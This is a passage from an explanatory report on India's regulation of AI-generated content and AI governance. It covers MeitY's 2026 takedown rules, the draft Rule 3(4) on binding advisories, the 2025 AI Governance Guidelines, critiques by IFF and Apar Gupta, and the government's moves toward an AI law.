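MeitY next notified rules on AI-generated content on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026). The rules extend platforms' existing duties to "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material made or altered with software to look real. Platforms must label lawful synthetic content and, where possible, attach metadata that helps trace it. Those with more than five million users must ask uploaders to declare AI-generated content and then check the declaration, according to LexisNexis.

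The deadline for acting on a valid order was cut from 36 hours to three. For non-consensual intimate images, nudity and impersonation, the limit is two hours from a complaint. Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026) says the three-hour limit applies to unlawful posts in general, not just deepfakes.

Officials said that 36 hours was too slow once a post had gone viral (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*). That is plainly true of intimate images. IFF replied that the shorter deadlines "eliminate any meaningful human review" and push platforms towards automated over-removal, in a statement reproduced in NewsClick's *New IT Rules violate digital rights, undermine constitutional protection* (2026). Its objection is strongest for political satire, where a reviewer needs to understand the joke. MeitY could have kept the two-hour limit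 for intimate images and allowed longer for political speech.

### The draft of 30 March 2026

Seven weeks later MeitY proposed to go further. Its draft Rule 3(4) would require platforms to follow the ministry's written advisories, clarifications and codes of practice, and would make compliance part of the due diligence on which safe harbour depends. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that platforms could previously contest an advisory or delay acting on it without a clearly defined legal consequence.

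The draft would also let the government's Inter-Departmental Committee, which hears complaints about news publishers, consider news and current affairs posts by ordinary users. The ministry could refer matters to the committee without a complaint. The existing definition of news and current affairs includes "noteworthy" content about recent social, political or cultural events. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) criticises this definition as broad enough to cover almost anything a user posts.

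In its notice, *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), MeitY called the changes "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty and make its directions easier to enforce. The draft does contain some safeguards, requiring each document to state its legal basis and scope and to be consistent with the Act and the rules. But the changes are more than procedural, because platforms could lose their immunity for not following advice that was previously unenforceable.

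Gupta criticised the draft in an interview with The Federal, *'Proposed changes to IT Act for digital content is censorship'*. He said advisories the public never saw could bind platforms, and that he had "not seen such non-transparent, binding advisories in other countries". He also objected to bringing ordinary users into the system and warned of selective enforcement, since political actors across parties spread misinformation. He said existing criminal law already dealt with misinformation and panic, and again recommended independent journalism and public broadcasting.

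The draft supports Gupta's point about secrecy, because nothing in it requires MeitY to publish its advisories. It gives less support to his warning that platforms might have to keep user data indefinitely, including records of what people watch. The draft only preserves retention duties that exist under the IT Act or other laws, and the two clauses it amends concern material removed after a notice and information collected at registration. Platforms would have to keep viewing histories only if some other provision required it.

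In its first response, published in NewsClick's *MeitY Draft Rules an SOS for Digital Rights* (2026), IFF also argued that the IT Act lets the government make rules only to carry out the Act, and that Rule 3(4) would create new obligations. It expected the rule to fail for the same reason as the fact-check unit. CCG, Dhawan's research centre, agreed that the rule would exceed the Act, and added that advisories would gain the force of rules without the ministry having to lay them before Parliament.

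In comments in The Wire's *Neither 'Clarificatory' Nor 'Procedural'* (2026), IFF cited a letter MeitY sent to X on 2 January 2026 as an example of how private such instructions can be. The letter was about X's chatbot Grok and alleged that the company had failed in its due diligence. IFF asked the ministry to withdraw the whole draft and pursue its aims through legislation in Parliament.

MeitY first allowed 15 days for comments, then extended the deadline to 29 April, for a total of 30 days. It promised not to disclose the submissions to anyone. In August an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might notify Rule 3(4) separately from the rest of the draft, so the rule was not yet in force. There is no sign that the ministry had notified it by early December 2026.

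Until it does, MeitY's advisories do not carry this explicit penalty. One of these advisories would help users. On 2 December, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported that the ministry had asked platforms to share government takedown notices with the people affected, though not blocking orders under section 69A. Dhawan had complained in 2023 that platforms did not tell users about such notices. Rule 3(4) could make this advisory enforceable too, but MeitY could do the same by putting the duty in a published rule.

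## How would the Act have regulated AI, and what did Gupta and IFF want instead?

MeitY proposed that the Digital India Act define and regulate "high-risk" AI, but it did not explain which systems it meant or whether they included the government's own. IFF mainly wants binding limits on the AI that the state uses in areas such as welfare and policing, and Gupta has warned of the risks of such uses in his own writing. In November 2025 the government chose voluntary guidelines, but by mid-2026 it was saying that India might need an AI law.

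### The high-risk AI proposal

In its slides, MeitY called for the "definition and regulation" of high-risk AI systems through a legal and institutional "quality testing framework". It named several things for the framework to examine:

- Algorithmic accountability, which usually means that whoever runs a system must be able to explain its decisions and answer for them. MeitY did not specify to whom.
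- "Zero-day threat" and vulnerability assessment, which is a security test. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the maker has a fix.
- AI-based ad targeting, in which software chooses who sees an advertisement.
- Content moderation, in which platforms use software to find and remove posts.

A single test could not cover all of these, since a system can be very secure and still discriminate, for example. The list is also odd for a passage on high risk, because it includes ad targeting but not policing, credit or welfare. An annex to the slides mentioned "high risk automated-decision making systems", which is closer to the usual meaning, but MeitY did not define those either. MeitY offered no risk levels or criteria, whereas the European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, as Mohanty and Sahu (2024) explain in *India's Advance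 on AI Regulation*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India.

The ministry also promised "digital user rights", including a right against discrimination and rights against automated decision-making. These might have helped individuals more than the testing framework, because a person could have relied on them without first proving that a system was high-risk. But a right against automated decisions could mean a right to refuse them, to know about them or to have a person review them, and the ministry did not say which it meant.

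It also left open who would decide whether a system was high-risk. If companies classified their own products, they would have an incentive to choose the lower category. If the ministry classified systems by rule, Parliament would have little say over which ones the law covered. For enforcement, MeitY proposed "a dedicated inquiry agency" and a specialised body to settle disputes, but did not say whether either would be independent of the government.

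The largest gap concerned the state's own use of software. MeitY wanted "digital entities" to carry out periodic risk assessments and be transparent about their algorithms, but it did not make clear whether a police force or a food department counted as one. One part of the Act was to cover digital government, but the slides on that subject offered easier and faster online services and set no limits on how officials could use software. The rules for intermediaries would not have filled the gap either, because intermediaries carry other people's content and a welfare department's fraud-detection software does not.

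### The "prism of user harm"

In April 2023, a month after the Bengaluru meeting, the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". Mohanty and Sahu cite this statement and the slides as evidence that the government was going back and forth between hands-off and more interventionist approaches.

At the Mumbai meeting in May, Chandrasekhar offered a way to reconcile the two positions. He said he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies and that the government would regulate AI only on the basis of user harm, Businessworld reported. The ministry would not ban anything "in the innovation space" unless it was linked to harm to users. Other ministries and existing regulators, such as the central bank and the securities regulator, could add their own safeguards.

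This approach has some appeal because it focuses on what a system does to people, so a company with a harmless product would not face heavy obligations just for using AI. But one legal expert told Mohanty and Sahu that AI regulation should be based on risk "because the harm has already occurred" by the time a harm-based law applies. This criticism is only partly fair to MeitY, whose slides also proposed testing and risk assessments, both of which can happen before any harm. Chandrasekhar did not explain how these measures fitted with the harm-based approach.

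The word "user" is also a problem. When a bank's software rejects a loan or a government's software cancels a benefit, the user is the bank or the government, and the person who loses out may never have used the system. Chandrasekhar spoke of protecting "Digital Nagariks" (digital citizens), which could include such people, but there was no draft to define the term.

In March 2024, within a year of saying it had no plan to regulate AI, the government issued an advisory telling companies to obtain its permission before deploying certain AI models. It had passed no law in the meantime. After sharp criticism, it withdrew the advisory and issued a milder one. An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that another agency was responsible for the first version and that MeitY preferred a "light touch".

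### Gupta's own statements

Gupta published two articles on India's AI policy in February 2026, both prompted by the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting the government hosted in Delhi that month.

On 15 February, the day before the summit opened, Gupta (2026) called the government's approach to AI "deregulatory and technocratic" in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*. He wrote that its policy documents omitted sensitive public uses such as policing and welfare, where the risks of wrongful imprisonment before trial and denial of food rations were "high and probable". IFF is slightly more generous about the 2025 Guidelines, acknowledging that they call for everyone who deploys AI, including public agencies, to handle complaints and explain decisions.

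Much of the article is about who ran the summit. Gupta counted 793 public events and found that government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, while multinational companies and industry associations helped organise another 35%. Words such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of the main plenaries. He described this keyword analysis as rough, and session titles are weak evidence of what a government will do.

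Gupta made a better case from India's record. When India hosted the G20 summit of large economies in 2023, the members adopted a framework for digital public infrastructure (shared state-backed systems for things like identity and payments) that included commitments on human rights and transparency. Around the same time, India passed a data protection law that lets the government exempt public bodies. Gupta concluded that people should not expect much from another declaration of principles.

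Gupta wrote the second article with Dey, a right-to-information campaigner, and it appeared in The Indian Express (2026) on 19 February. It concerns a change the data protection law made to the Right to Information Act. Previously, officials could withhold personal information if it was unrelated to any public activity or interest, but had to release even private details where the public interest required it. Dey and Gupta argued that the amended law exempts any "personal information", which is broad enough to include a name or a photograph. They thought this would leave citizens unable to fight corruption or challenge arbitrary power, and with no real say in how India uses information for AI.

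This matters for automated welfare because lists of beneficiaries contain names. If a department can refuse to release such a list, outsiders will struggle to check whether its software is removing the right people. Neither article describes what an AI law should contain, and IFF is the main source for that.

### IFF's case against the 2025 Guidelines

MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) calls them "non-binding soft law". IFF set out its objections later that month in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*.

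IFF objected strongly to one of the seven principles, "innovation over restraint", under which "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". IFF took this to mean that regulators who are uncertain should presume in favour of deployment and act once harms are "real and specific". It feared that people who depend on the state for essential services would become test subjects. The principle is weaker than that reading suggests, because other things are not equal when a system could cost someone their food or their liberty. But officials would make that judgement, and they may also be the people who want to deploy the system.

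IFF also criticised the reliance on voluntary measures, arguing that self-regulation tends to delay accountability in a fast-moving and profitable industry. MeitY wanted companies to publish transparency reports and "model cards" (short descriptions of what a model does and where it fails), and to have outsiders audit their systems. The ministry would consider making some of these measures compulsory if the voluntary approach proved inadequate over the next nine to twelve months, a period that ended between August and November 2026.

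IFF had asked MeitY to ground its policy explicitly in Articles 14, 19 and 21 of the Constitution. An earlier draft had touched on constitutional morality, but by IFF's account the final text relies on terms such as "people first" and "fairness", and refers to fundamental rights only indirectly. IFF worried that an unfair system would then count as poor practice and not as a legal wrong. This concern is stronger for private companies than for government departments, because fundamental rights mainly bind the state, and departments must obey the Constitution whether or not a policy document mentions it. IFF wants a law that people could also use against a company whose algorithm discriminates.

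IFF's remaining major objection was to the oversight bodies. The Guidelines recommended an inter-ministerial AI Governance Group, a committee of experts and a stronger AI Safety Institute. IFF complained that all three would sit within MeitY's "administrative orbit", with no guaranteed independence, no reserved places for civil society and no clear power to stop a harmful system. An inter-ministerial group would still be part of the government whose systems it had to restrain, even if it did not belong solely to MeitY. Nadkarni reports that the government set up a version of this group in April 2026.

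IFF welcomed the new bodies as a step towards building the state's capacity to govern AI. It also liked the repeated recognition that AI is risky and probabilistic (it produces likely answers, which can be wrong), and thought MeitY had improved on the draft's plan to label AI-generated content with identity markers.

### What IFF wants instead

IFF wants Parliament to put AI governance on a statutory basis, with people's constitutional rights as the starting point. Its demands, together with the safeguards it faulted MeitY for leaving out, come to roughly this:

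- binding duties for high-risk uses, with the strictest standard for the state
- public registers of the algorithms that agencies use in welfare and policing
- a right to a human alternative for essential services
- oversight that is independent of the ministry and can halt a harmful system
- an ombudsman or tribunal for people whom algorithms have harmed
- published impact assessments and summaries of audits
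- compulsory testing for discrimination
- access under the Right to Information Act to details of public algorithms and AI purchases

The last demand addresses a practical obstacle, which IFF's article in The Wire illustrates with Digi Yatra, a facial recognition scheme for air passengers. A private non-profit company runs it, and the authorities have declared it outside the Right to Information Act. A register of state algorithms would need to cover such arrangements, or agencies could avoid it by contracting the work out.

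In February 2026, IFF and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate published a report calling for a ban on predictive policing and on facial recognition for mass surveillance. According to Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026), the two groups warned that predictive policing software can learn from officers' past bias and then send officers back to the same communities. They also called for independent oversight and risk assessments whenever a state authority buys, develops or deploys AI.

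These proposals are more specific than anything in the 2023 slides, but they do not amount to a bill. IFF wrote that it was still working out what "specific shape" the legal recognition of AI harms should take. For instance, it has not settled which uses should count as high-risk, which was also the main gap in MeitY's plan. IFF lacks a ministry's drafting staff, but anyone writing the law would have to decide this.

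Most of the civil society representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu consulted in 2024 thought India should not adopt a general AI law, at least for the time being, and one scholar worried that such a law would lack nuance. One activist made an exception for the government's own use of AI, saying it called for "immediate intervention" because it was more likely to affect people's legal rights. A narrow law on the government's use of AI might therefore attract wider support than a general one.

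### The government's case for existing law

On 19 December 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage. It argued that the IT Act and data protection law could address many of the risks and that existing regulators could supervise their own industries, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). It named bias, discrimination and exclusion among the possible harms, so it recognised that the problems IFF described could occur.

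Finance offers some support for this approach. Nadkarni reports that in June 2026 the central bank gave banks until the end of the month to submit assessments of their exposure to cyber risks from advanced AI, and then published draft guidance on managing the risks of the models they use. A regulator that already understands banks can probably write better rules for their software than a new AI authority could. Industry had a different reason to resist a new law. The predominant view among the companies Mohanty and Sahu consulted was that strict regulation would stifle innovation.

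Welfare and policing are harder for the government to explain. A bank answers to an outside regulator, but a food department that installs faulty software may have no one outside checking it.

### Illustration: a cancelled ration card

Suppose a state's food department uses software to find families who are too well off for subsidised grain. The software wrongly matches a labourer with a car owner of the same name and cancels his family's ration card. The family learns of this only when the shop turns them away.

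If Parliament had enacted the proposals in the 2023 slides, the family might have relied on the right against automated decisions and taken the case to the new adjudicatory body. That could have been a quick remedy, but only if the final text covered government departments and the right included a review by a person.

Under the 2025 Guidelines, the department should have a complaints procedure and be able to give an explanation the family can understand. A conscientious department might correct the mistake within days. If the department ignores the Guidelines, the family cannot use them to force it to act, and may never find out that software was involved.

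IFF's proposal would help the family more. A public register would show that the department uses the software, and the family could insist that an official check the record. If the same error had affected thousands of households, an independent body could order the department to stop using the system. This would cost money, because human reviewers need salaries and the department probably bought the software to save staff time. It might also be slow. The family would benefit most from a rule that the grain continues until a person has reviewed the case, but IFF does not list this among its demands.

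The family already has remedies. The National Food Security Act, 2013, provides for district officers who hear complaints about rations, and the family could also petition a High Court. These may be enough to correct one obvious mistake if the family has the time and knowledge to contest it. Registers, audits and independent oversight would help most in finding a fault that affects thousands of people who each think they are the only one, because individual complaints and petitions are much less suited to that.

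### The return of an AI law in 2026

In June 2026 Vaishnaw called for a new AI law, six months after the government had told Parliament that a general one was unnecessary. According to The Pioneer, Krishnan said on 3 July that existing law had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation".

When Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on 8 October, he said its most important subject would be safety, and he also mentioned deepfakes and skills, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reports that user harm was on the agenda again. Vaishnaw wanted a "techno-legal solution" that combined technology and regulation, and he expected industry to take primary responsibility for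 tackling the risks. IFF had criticised both ideas when they appeared in the 2025 Guidelines. It considers self-regulation inadequate and fears that technical tools for tracing who did what could deepen surveillance unless the law limits them.

By 23 October Vaishnaw was firmer about the need for a law, saying the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold", according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He now promised the consultation paper in the "coming weeks". He also said human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses. A legal duty to provide that oversight could help the family in the ration example. But EconoTimes reported that the sectors he named as adopting AI rapidly were banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance. He gave no draft obligations for any of them.

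It is therefore still unknown whether the law will bind the state, and the question is becoming more urgent. Ministries have sent in about 762 suggestions for where and how to apply AI, according to Nadkarni. Like IFF, *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) wanted the government to accept limits on its own systems. It argued for a risk-based law, modelled partly on the European one, that would hold the state to the same standard as business.

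The paper is still unpublished, and Hindustan Times linked the timing of the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption. Neither Gupta nor IFF appears to have commented publicly on the promised paper.
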